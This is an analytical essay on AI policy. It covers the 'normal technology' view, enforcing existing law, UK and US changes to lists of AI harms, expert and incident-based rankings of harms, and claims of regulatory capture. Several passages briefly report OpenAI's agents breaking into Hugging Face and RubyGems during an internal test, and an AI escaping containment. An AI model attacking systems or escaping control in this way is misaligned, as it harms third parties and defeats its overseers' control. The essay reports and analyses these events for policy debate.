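People who put frontier, everyday or structural harms first all want governments to do something new about AI. Others think governments should mostly do familiar things better, or worry about fewer harms. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would concentrate on protecting hospitals, power grids and other likely targets, and put far fewer restrictions on AI models. Some critics of the industry want governments to start by enforcing existing laws. In 2025 the British and American governments took some harms off official lists, partly because they thought judging those harms was a political matter.

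### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can stay in control of, and that its effects depend on how quickly people take it up. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still have large effects. Researchers have to invent new methods, companies have to turn these into products, and organisations have to change how they work before they can use the products well. Each stage limits how quickly AI can have an effect, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic effects to take decades. If they are right, AI's harms, such as inequality, will resemble those of earlier technologies, and drastic measures against a superintelligence would make things worse.

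Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) mainly recommends resilience, a system's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. It questions policies based on the probability of a catastrophe, because nobody has data on AI disasters like the records insurers use to set prices. Resilience doesn't require a forecast. A hospital with good computer security is safer whether the attacker is a teenager, a foreign government or a group of runaway AI agents, so officials can protect it without deciding which category of harm they are preventing.

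The journalist Derek Thompson accepted this account of jobs but not of risk. He argued that AI develops dangerous abilities its makers do not foresee, which justifies "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A measure needs stronger justification for each of these features it has. Banning the release of a model because someone might use it to make a weapon has the first two, and doing so by emergency order would add the third.

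They also doubt that such a ban would work for long. Controls on nuclear weapons have had some success because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, a government would therefore have to restrict open models, license new releases, and expand these restrictions as the technology improved.

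Kapoor and Narayanan's preferred precedent is computer security. When worms spread across the early internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies improved their software, patched it more often and paid people who reported flaws. Programs that find flaws automatically have outperformed humans for years, and anyone can download them, but they have become important tools for defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan would treat biological weapons similarly. An attacker with instructions from a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials.

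The best objection to relying on resilience is that it takes too long. Slow adoption may protect workers, but Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change. Models went from beating the AI Security Institute's small test network to beating its hardest one in eight months, and few school districts could rebuild their computer systems that fast. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and they admit that the American government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires.

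They reply that restrictions only postpone the problem. If a ban keeps a capability from attackers for a few months, the defences still have to be ready by the end of them. This is convincing, but it is also a reason to want the extra months. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, since they regard testing before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. So on cyberattacks they are closer to supporters of a frontier category than the word "normal" suggests.

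The Hugging Face incident poses a problem for both sides' arguments. The attack came from an internal test, so a ban on releasing the model would not have prevented it. Better security at Hugging Face might have helped, but OpenAI was much better placed to contain its own agents than Hugging Face was to keep them out.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) updated the position in November and announced STABL, a research organisation to work on it. They describe two opposing camps. One expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. It includes many AI chief executives, but also some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe. The other camp treats existing professions and institutions as fixed and wants technology to fit around them. On medicine, for example, the first camp expects AI to cure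 nearly all diseases quickly, while the second points out that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept this but ask whether trials could be made faster. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central.

The November essay depends less than the earlier one on doubts about what AI can do. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Kapoor and colleagues now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced, and they plan to repeat the tests with better models. A different result would be a problem for their policy, because faster progress would leave less time to build resilience.

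### Enforcing the laws that exist

Resilience works best against attacks. It helps less when a teenager confides in a chatbot, which is not an attack, or when a program rejects a job applicant, who has no defences to strengthen. Critics of the industry point out that consumer, competition and liability law already covers many such cases.

Wimbish and Dayen made this argument in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (2026), published in September in The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine. A former Anthropic researcher had just said that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade", and they thought the resulting panic was a terrible setting for making policy. They also suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending so much money, not because they were worried about safety. Even if that were true, it would not show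 that the danger was imaginary.

Their better point is about competition law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed letting the biggest AI companies coordinate a slowdown, and the leading firms were reportedly setting up their own standards organisation. Wimbish and Dayen call this "cartelization". Rivals who agree to hold back their products normally risk breaking competition law, whatever their reasons. A new safety law that exempted them could remove a protection the public already has.

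Existing law can also reach harms that the lists of AI harms leave out. Copyright disputes fit none of the Institute for Law & AI's six categories, but Matthew Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, counts 142 American copyright cases against AI companies. He represents the plaintiffs in eight of them, so he has an interest in the outcome. He complains that science-fiction scenarios do nothing for realistic policy, although he accepts that an AI could hack its way out of containment, because this has already happened.

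Existing law only partly covers the five test cases. It applies to the hiring tool and, if the states suing OpenAI win, to cases like that of the chatbot, but no law requires a firm to hire beginners. Making a biological weapon is already a crime, but prosecuting the person who made it would come too late for the victims, and it is less clear what the model's developer would owe them. The break-in is hard to fit under American computer-crime law, which is mainly aimed at people who deliberately enter a system without permission, because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A negligence suit might succeed, but damages for a limited loss would be small for a company of OpenAI's size.

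Enforcement also depends on who is in office, which is the hardest objection for these critics to answer. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for a review of every investigation begun under the previous administration by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer and competition law. The review is meant to ensure that these investigations do not rely on theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation", and the plan also recommends changing or cancelling past orders that do so. Critics who rely on existing law may also find the government opposing them in court. In September 2026, as Butterick notes, the federal government filed a statement in a copyright case supporting the companies' position that training AI on protected works is fair use, which would make it lawful without permission.

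Defenders of existing law can reply that it has many enforcers, since state attorneys general and private citizens can sue without the federal government's permission, and that a new federal statute would be just as vulnerable to a change of government. This is a good reply as long as Congress leaves state laws in place. But most of these cases can't begin until someone has been injured or misled.

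That limit matters most for frontier threats. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* accuses the left of largely refusing to engage seriously with AI, and the criticism is partly fair here. Wimbish and Dayen say the frenzy deepened after events such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems and Anthropic's announcement that it had stopped scientists' work that could have led to biological weapons. These events have already happened, so anyone who thinks existing law is enough has to explain which law would have prevented the attack and the scientists' work.

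### The argument that some harms do not belong on the list

People who want a shorter list argue that some harms are too vague or too political for officials to judge. To act against misinformation, for instance, officials have to decide which statements are false, and a government could use that power against its opponents. The Chinese rules on national unity show that the fear of censorship is realistic. In the West, the word "safety" had also become very broad by 2024. Wang (2024) observes in *Contesting AI Safety* that the word seemed to cover everything from civil rights and job losses to biosecurity in President Biden's executive order on AI.

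Efforts to prevent catastrophes can threaten free speech too. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. Congress narrowed the offence before passing the bill, so that it applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. This suggests that a vaguely defined harm can sometimes be defined more narrowly instead of being removed from the list.

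### Britain changes "Safety" to "Security"

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and promised to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set four priorities for the institute's tests: capabilities that could help criminals or weapon-makers, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The effects on society included biased outputs, systemic discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to trust in democratic institutions.

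In February 2025 the UK's new government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government's announcement, says that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Its remit still included biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. It gained a team to study criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse, so it dropped one kind of everyday harm while doing more about another.

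In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle explained the change by saying that the institute's staff are scientists and should not be deciding what counts as bias or discrimination. He kept loss of control on the list and said it would be catastrophic. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted its focus had been on security "from the start". That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which made effects on society one of the four priorities.

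Kyle's reason has some merit, because people disagree about what fairness requires. But scientists could measure how a model treats different groups and leave ministers to decide what is acceptable. They already do something similar with weapons, measuring a model's abilities while the government decides how much danger to tolerate.

The obvious objection is that bias continues after a public body stops studying it. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) answered that his department was dealing with bias through its work on AI assurance and a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. This is a reasonable answer, since one institute does not have to do everything, but the AI Security Institute gets access to leading models before their release, and Kyle did not say that the people working on fairness would get the same. The institute still studies how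 AI could influence people's views and how society could become more resilient, so the change was smaller than the new name suggests.

### The United States removes some harms and adds another

In the United States, the AI Action Plan told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from a voluntary guide. NIST published the guide in 2023 to help organisations manage the risks of AI.

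CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* points out that the guide does not specifically mention misinformation, so there is little to delete on that subject. However, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) does discuss harmful bias, inequitable outcomes and damage to the environment. How much of this NIST removes will depend on how broadly it reads its instructions. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) still listed the deletions among the agency's tasks in March, and in August the guide's web page carried a notice that a revised version was in progress.

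The plan still covers many other harms, with measures on biological weapons, cyberattacks and deepfakes. Federal agencies are to study AI's effect on jobs, and NIST is to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

On the day the plan appeared, President Trump signed an order that added another harm, ideological bias in AI models. The Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) warns that this bias can distort models' answers, and calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI". Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments, unless a user asks for them or can readily see them.

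Critics can object that the administration replaced one set of political harms with another. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. The executive order names only one ideology, DEI, and its definition of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which many social scientists study as facts about the world. A later president could use the same rule against other ideas. R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* supports the plan but calls its provision on ideological bias unnecessary regulation.

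The administration's defenders can fairly reply that the order covers only what the government buys and says officials should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. A company can satisfy part of the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, the standing instructions it gives a model. Some of the outputs the order criticizes are also plainly inaccurate, whatever one thinks of diversity, such as images that change the race of the Founding Fathers.

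This reply works well for truth-seeking but less well for neutrality, because officials still have to decide which judgments are partisan. The order also has more force than the guide NIST is rewriting, so if misinformation is too political for the guide, it is strange for the order to cover ideological bias. A company can ignore the guide without penalty, but a supplier that breaks the neutrality terms and fails to fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for shutting the model down.

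## Whether unlike harms can be ranked on one scale

If governments could measure every AI harm on one scale, they could start with the worst and argue less about which harms belong on an official list. They could try to rank harms using expert forecasts, records of past incidents or what worries the public, but each method puts different harms near the top.

### Expert judgement

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare the 24 risks in MIT's AI Risk Repository. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The team ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial pieces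 of research. Nearly half worked at universities, and nine at frontier AI companies. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the team says the bank did not influence the results.

Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. "Substantial" harm, the middle level, meant, for example, up to 99 deaths or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and then assuming that they would make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

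The team turned these answers into an average severity from 1 to 5. One expert on fairness, for instance, gave discrimination a 70% chance of substantial harm (level 3) and a 30% chance of severe harm (level 4). That works out at 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4, or 3.3. These five risks had the highest averages across the panel:

| Risk | Average severity without new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 without new safeguards | Chance with cost-effective safeguards |
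|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The list is balanced across the three kinds of harm. Dangerous capabilities and weapons are frontier threats, while competition and concentrated power are structural. False information can be an everyday harm, as when a chatbot gives someone bad medical advice.

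The order within the list means very little, because only 0.05 of a point separates the first risk from the fifth. The order also changed once the experts allowed for cost-effective safeguards. They then gave environmental harm a 12% chance of catastrophe, the same as weapons and cyberattacks, and gave inequality and unemployment 11%. Competition between developers dropped well below both. The environmental figure comes from the smallest group of specialists, only 34 people.

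The averages also hide the difference between a bad outcome and a disastrous one. The fairness expert saw no chance of a catastrophe from discrimination, yet the resulting score of 3.3 is close to the top of the table. Averaging on a five-point scale treats the step from severe to catastrophic as equal to the step from negligible to minor. A risk that is certain to do substantial harm therefore scores 3, the same as a risk with an even chance of doing negligible or catastrophic harm. If the harm is deaths, the first risk kills at most 99 people, while the second kills an average of at least half a million.

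Using a single scale also requires deciding how much of one harm equals a given amount of another. In this study, election interference is at the same level as a loss of between $10,000 and $1 million, an equivalence few voters would accept. The dollar value of a life also varies between levels. At the bottom of the "substantial" level, one death counts the same as a $1 million loss, but at the bottom of the "catastrophic" level, a million deaths count the same as a $100 billion loss, or $100,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their levels may not match across harms, and suggest, for example, that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million.

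The financial threshold lets everyday harms count as catastrophes too. One expert thought it would be extremely hard to keep the cost of biased AI decisions below $20 billion a year. Over five years that comes to $100 billion, though each victim might lose no more than a job or a loan. This may help explain why the study's panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody added safeguards.

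*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page about its study, says that these risks "carry" such a probability and that most risk management frameworks would call it intolerable. The paper more carefully describes the numbers as summaries of what experts believe, and warns against combining them. If eighteen risks were independent and each had a 10% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%, but the experts never estimated that figure, and the risks are probably linked.

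There are good reasons to think the numbers are too high. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. Some of the panel volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That allows for a tenfold difference, so a panel estimate of 10% would count as agreeing with a forecast of 1%. The study is good evidence that informed people take a wide range of AI risks seriously, but it cannot show which risk is worst.

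### Recorded incidents

Records of past harm require no forecasting. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker covers 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database. A language model reads the reports of each incident and rates the incident on 13 kinds of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. MIT AI Risk Initiative added three of these kinds to CSET's list: psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and child sexual exploitation.

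The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the share of recorded incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. It also found that tools for making images, voices and video now account for about half of all reports. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. Scams and impersonation formed the largest group, with 27 incidents, and harms involving jobs, prices and profiling formed the smallest, with five.

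This order has little in common with the experts'. The MIT AI Risk Initiative noted that an older version of the tracker had only one incident with more than negligible environmental damage, yet the Delphi panel put environmental harm among the risks most likely to become catastrophic even with safeguards. Both results could be right, because a data centre can use a great deal of electricity for years without causing an event that anyone would report. The tracker misses most job losses for the same reason, so a low count does not show that they matter less than scams.

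Even where there is a clear event, people disagree about how bad it was. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the same reports of ten incidents and rated the severity of each. Their agreement was 0.31, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then discussed their differences and settled on shared answers. Several language models matched those answers at least as well as the two reviewers had matched each other. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to rate thousands of incidents cheaply, but the reviewers had agreed little with each other, and the pilot covered only ten incidents.

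The bigger problem is that most harms never reach a database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that an incident has to pass. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and pass the record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit its definition. Small differences at each filter multiply. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose one harm has a 90% chance of passing each filter and another has a 50% chance. About 53% of cases of the first would end up in the database, compared with fewer than 2% of the second, so the first could look 30 times as common even if the two were equally frequent.

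The cases most likely to be reported are sudden, dramatic and new, with a victim who speaks English and has the means to complain. A fatal driverless car crash usually gets an investigation and extensive press coverage. Someone in a remote area whose benefits shrink slowly may not know that a computer made the decision. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, found the same weakness. Growing dependence on a chatbot seldom produces a single event to report, and every account in the collection came from someone other than the child, such as a journalist or a lawyer.

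Editors' choices affect the totals too. Atherton became interested in fake political videos in Kosovo and searched the local press for earlier cases. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 incidents in the roundup's political group concern Kosovo. Without them, political manipulation, the second-largest group, would have 11 incidents, the same number as harms from chatbots. Atherton warns readers not to treat the groups as a measure of how often harms occur. The extra search was still worthwhile, because it preserved cases that the international press had mostly ignored.

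Databases also count very different things. The OECD (2025) monitor, which groups news stories automatically and includes hazards as well as harms, lists about 17,000 entries, roughly ten times as many as the MIT tracker. But it still depends on what the news covers. Ledford found that the OECD monitor's incidents affecting workers were concentrated in arts and entertainment, and suggested that the press may give that industry too much weight. The Hollywood strikes over AI, for instance, got heavy coverage.

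Trends are hard to read for the same reason. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that AI-related incident reports had risen 50% in a year. Some of that growth could come from wider use of AI and some from reporters paying more attention. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes an opposite effect, in which journalists lose interest in failures that have become routine. The paper suggests that this growing under-reporting is probably the stronger of the two effects.

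Statisticians could correct some of the distortions in incident counts. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes treating AI incidents as health officials treat cases of a disease. Statisticians would divide the number of incidents by a measure of how much people use the system, adjust for reporting delays, and use internet search data to spot rises caused by publicity. With good figures on use, officials could find out whether one chatbot is more dangerous than another, but they would still have no common scale for comparing a suicide with a stolen pension.

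### Public concern

Governments could also rank harms by how much people worry about them. Concern is a weak guide to danger, but the public will suffer the harms and pay for the remedies, so its priorities deserve some weight in their own right.

How the public ranks AI harms depends on how pollsters ask. If they ask about each harm separately, people can say they are very worried about all of them. If they make people choose, they get a ranking, but only of the harms on their list. Asking "Are you worried about AI?" can't produce a ranking, because one person may be thinking of their job and another of human extinction.

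The Delphi study shows that even experts rank risks differently depending on the question they are asked. Saeri and colleagues also asked the whole panel to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27%, followed by concentrated power, with 24%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but only twentieth for severity. Some of the gap may come from who answered, since everyone could pick any risk as a top concern, while only specialists rated each risk's severity. The panel may also have been concerned about something the severity scale left out.

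The choice of categories also affected this ranking, even though ranking was supposed to make that choice matter less. Disinformation campaigns came third with 22.1%, and the loss of a shared sense of reality was close behind with 21.6%. Many people would call these one problem. If the survey had combined them, they would have ranked first, unless more than three-quarters of the experts who chose loss of shared reality had also chosen disinformation.

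News coverage also indicates what the public hears about, and probably influences what people worry about. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used the language model GPT-4o to pick out 20,935 articles that described effects of AI, then sorted the harmful effects into MIT's seven domains. Socioeconomic and environmental harms were the most common. Harms from how people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, got less attention.

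The order varied with the country and the politics of the outlet. Israeli and Indian outlets gave a much smaller share of their coverage to socioeconomic and environmental harms than outlets in the other four countries did. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious uses of AI, while left-leaning ones wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental harms. A lawmaker who ranked harms by what voters read would therefore get a different ranking for each party's supporters.

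Allaham and colleagues could use only articles that were free to read, and they stopped collecting before most of the chatbot lawsuits and well before the break-in at Hugging Face. News coverage has probably shifted since then. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the OECD monitor's stories into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and others are fading. Less coverage of a harm does not necessarily mean that it has become rarer.

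### Adding up expected deaths

A more direct approach is to compare harms by their expected value, which is the size of each harm multiplied by its probability. According to Saeri and colleagues, ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, advises organisations to set priorities this way.

Suppose that faulty medical AI kills 500 people a year, a figure nobody disputes, and that each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that someone uses AI to start an epidemic that kills a million people. The epidemic ranks higher on expected deaths, with 1,000 a year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the epidemic's expected deaths fall to 100 a year and medical AI ranks higher. The order changes at 1 in 2,000.

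Nobody has measured that chance, and waiting will not reveal it. If the yearly chance were 1 in 1,000, the probability of ten years without an epidemic would be 99%. If it were 1 in 10,000, the probability would be 99.9%. A decade without an epidemic would therefore do little to show which figure was right, and by then AI would have changed so much that the original question would be out of date. Researchers can measure parts of the problem, such as how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory. They also need to know how many people would try and how many of those would succeed, but they have very little evidence on either.

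Very large disasters make the calculation even less stable. Saeri and colleagues mention earlier forecasting tournaments that gave probabilities of catastrophe between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, using stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths. A disaster of that size means 80,000 expected deaths at the lower probability and 2.8 million at the higher. Even the lower number far exceeds 500 deaths a year over the same period. Someone worried about catastrophe can reasonably reply that this is why small chances deserve attention, just as people insure against unlikely fires. But the method also lets anyone push a harm up the ranking by imagining a big enough disaster and giving it a probability too small to check.

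A government can also sometimes prevent more harm by addressing the smaller danger. In the example, suppose the same budget could either fix the medical software and prevent 90% of the deaths, or pay for safeguards that cut the chance of an epidemic by a tenth. Fixing the software would save 450 lives a year. If the chance of an epidemic is 1 in 1,000, the safeguards would save an expected 100 lives, so the money should go to the software even though the epidemic is the larger expected harm. If the safeguards cut the chance by half, they would save an expected 500 lives and be the better use of the money. The Delphi panel did not compare the cost or effectiveness of particular remedies, so its ranking of dangers does not show which to address first.

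Adding up deaths leaves out whether there is time to respond and whether society can recover. Software that kills 500 people a year would take 2,000 years to kill as many as an epidemic that kills a million. That leaves time to correct the software, but the epidemic may leave no time to respond. If the epidemic also destroyed governments or scientific institutions, survivors might never recover what they had lost.

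The sum also leaves out who dies and whether they consented to the risk. It is the same whether the 500 victims are a cross-section of the population or disabled people who all depend on one public programme. A patient who agrees to an experimental treatment accepts some danger in the hope of getting better, but someone who has never used AI hasn't agreed to its risks and may not benefit from it. The Delphi panel judged users and the wider public highly vulnerable to nearly all 24 risks, but mostly gave them no more than moderate responsibility for addressing them. Two risks with the same severity score could therefore differ greatly in how fairly they spread the danger.

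A government could try to include these concerns by giving some deaths more weight than others. At a 1-in-10,000 chance, the epidemic would rank above medical AI if each death in an irreversible disaster counted more than five times as much as an ordinary one. Some people would find that weighting reasonable, and others would count every death equally. Better records and forecasts would improve the other numbers in the calculation, but they cannot determine how much weight each death should get.

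## Who chooses the categories

Forecasts and databases cannot settle whether a lost job belongs on the same list as an epidemic, so a fairly small group usually decides, such as the safety staff of an AI company, the officials drafting a summit declaration or the chairs of an expert panel. Critics suspect that groups close to the industry pick the categories that suit it. Their suspicion has some basis in several cases, although companies have not all wanted the same categories, and governments have often had their own reasons for their choices.

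### Company safety frameworks

In a safety framework, a developer names the dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and explains what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write their own frameworks. The International AI Safety Report counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

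Most of the lists are short. Microsoft tracks chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and "advanced autonomy", which covers a model's ability to do expert work such as AI research on its own. Microsoft consulted experts inside and outside the company but made the choice itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft a score of 13% for its classification of known risks. The reviewers wanted better reasons for leaving out persuasion and loss of control.

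A company can also change its list without anyone else's approval. In its first framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. In April 2025 it dropped persuasion from the tracked categories and said it would deal with the problem through its rules for users. Google DeepMind, which had access to the same published research, added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September.

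These core lists omit discrimination, job losses and teenagers' attachment to chatbots. Companies address some of these harms in other policies, but the safety framework is generally the document that can delay a release.

The lists now matter outside the companies too. California's frontier law of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other serious crimes by unsupervised AI, and models that evade control. Anthropic's draft federal bill has much the same list. The dates make it hard to establish whether legislators copied the companies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 singled out models that could help make such weapons, carry out cyberattacks or evade human control. He signed it about six weeks after Anthropic published its policy and before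 OpenAI published its framework. Companies and officials had been negotiating voluntary commitments that summer, so either side could have borrowed from the other. The companies more clearly contributed the format, in which the developer writes the document it must follow.

### The cultural capture argument

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as policy that harms the public interest because of industry influence. In the classic version, established firms persuade a regulator to keep competitors out. *Cultural capture among regulators* (Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie, 2025), a review of 39 studies, defines cultural capture as social and psychological processes that bring regulators' beliefs into line with those of the companies they regulate and push other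 views aside. Regular contact and shared networks can be enough to cause it, without any bribe or threat.

Domino and Weedon apply the idea to lists of AI risks. A company writes a taxonomy for practical reasons, such as setting priorities or meeting legal requirements, and publishes it as a contribution to public debate. Officials who need terms for a new subject adopt the company's. "Safeguard" and "mitigation" draw attention to what an engineer can do to a model, while "remedy" would draw it to what an injured person is owed.

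Domino and Weedon's example is from June 2026, when the American government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Officials cited a possible jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that might unlock cyberattack capabilities. Anthropic disputed this, and the government later lifted the restrictions. Domino and Weedon complain that the public discussion was about capabilities and thresholds, although the government had given no clear process or standard of evidence. Anthropic then supplied the categories for discussing future disputes by publishing a framework for grading the severity of jailbreaks.

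Wei and colleagues drew on 17 interviews with policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting as a way companies influence policy. A British think-tank expert described workshops at which companies help policymakers decide which harms are salient. An AI ethics researcher said companies keep attention on generated text and images, so police, military and surveillance uses get less scrutiny. An executive at an American think tank thought documents like Anthropic's policy were setting the agenda for regulation. In seven interviews, experts also mentioned status, including officials' deference to engineers and famous executives.

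Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy had been captured. They worried more about companies securing weak rules, or none, than about the wrong harms getting onto the list. The interviews took place in early 2024, before most of the frameworks existed, so people might answer differently now. Interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation. That range makes capture hard to prove, because proving it requires first showing that a policy goes against the public interest.

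In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for capture in 100 articles about the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases that fitted their 27 patterns of corporate influence. Articles about contested events are likely to mention lobbying but don't reliably show how often it fails, so the total is weak evidence of who won. The content of the cases is more useful, because the dominant narrative, that regulation stifles innovation, is an argument against rules on catastrophes as much as rules on bias.

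In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies for the 24 risks in MIT's repository. Among the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. This also fits badly with the idea that the industry uses catastrophe to distract people from everyday harms, since a distraction campaign should have produced roughly the opposite pattern.

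The study covers only publicly traded companies, however, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which have talked about catastrophe more than almost anyone. Companies also have a legal reason to warn investors about discrimination, because victims can sue. Almost none of the 200 companies acknowledged the concentration of power or a race to deploy AI at the expense of safety, though the experts in the earlier Delphi study had put both among the most severe risks. This supports the critics, because it is hard to describe either risk without criticising the companies that write the documents. The companies also barely mentioned dangerous capabilities, which is harder to explain by self-interest.

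People use the capture argument to support opposite policies. *Brainrot* (2026), which covers addiction and the loss of skills, calls these risks overlooked in its title. It draws a parallel with regulatory capture and links current safety priorities to corporate initiatives and technical research, which suggests that the list of harms should be longer. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns against regulating in haste, because lawmakers who don't understand a new technology turn to the dominant firms for advice. This suggests passing fewer new laws. Anyone who alleges capture therefore needs to show what a particular company did and what changed as a result.

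### From Bletchley to Geneva

Host governments have had the most influence over what the international summits cover. Britain held the first in November 2023 at Bletchley Park and limited it to frontier AI. The declaration, which 28 countries and the EU endorsed, stated that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI" and named misuse, control and cybersecurity. It also recognised human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, although these were not the summit's focus.

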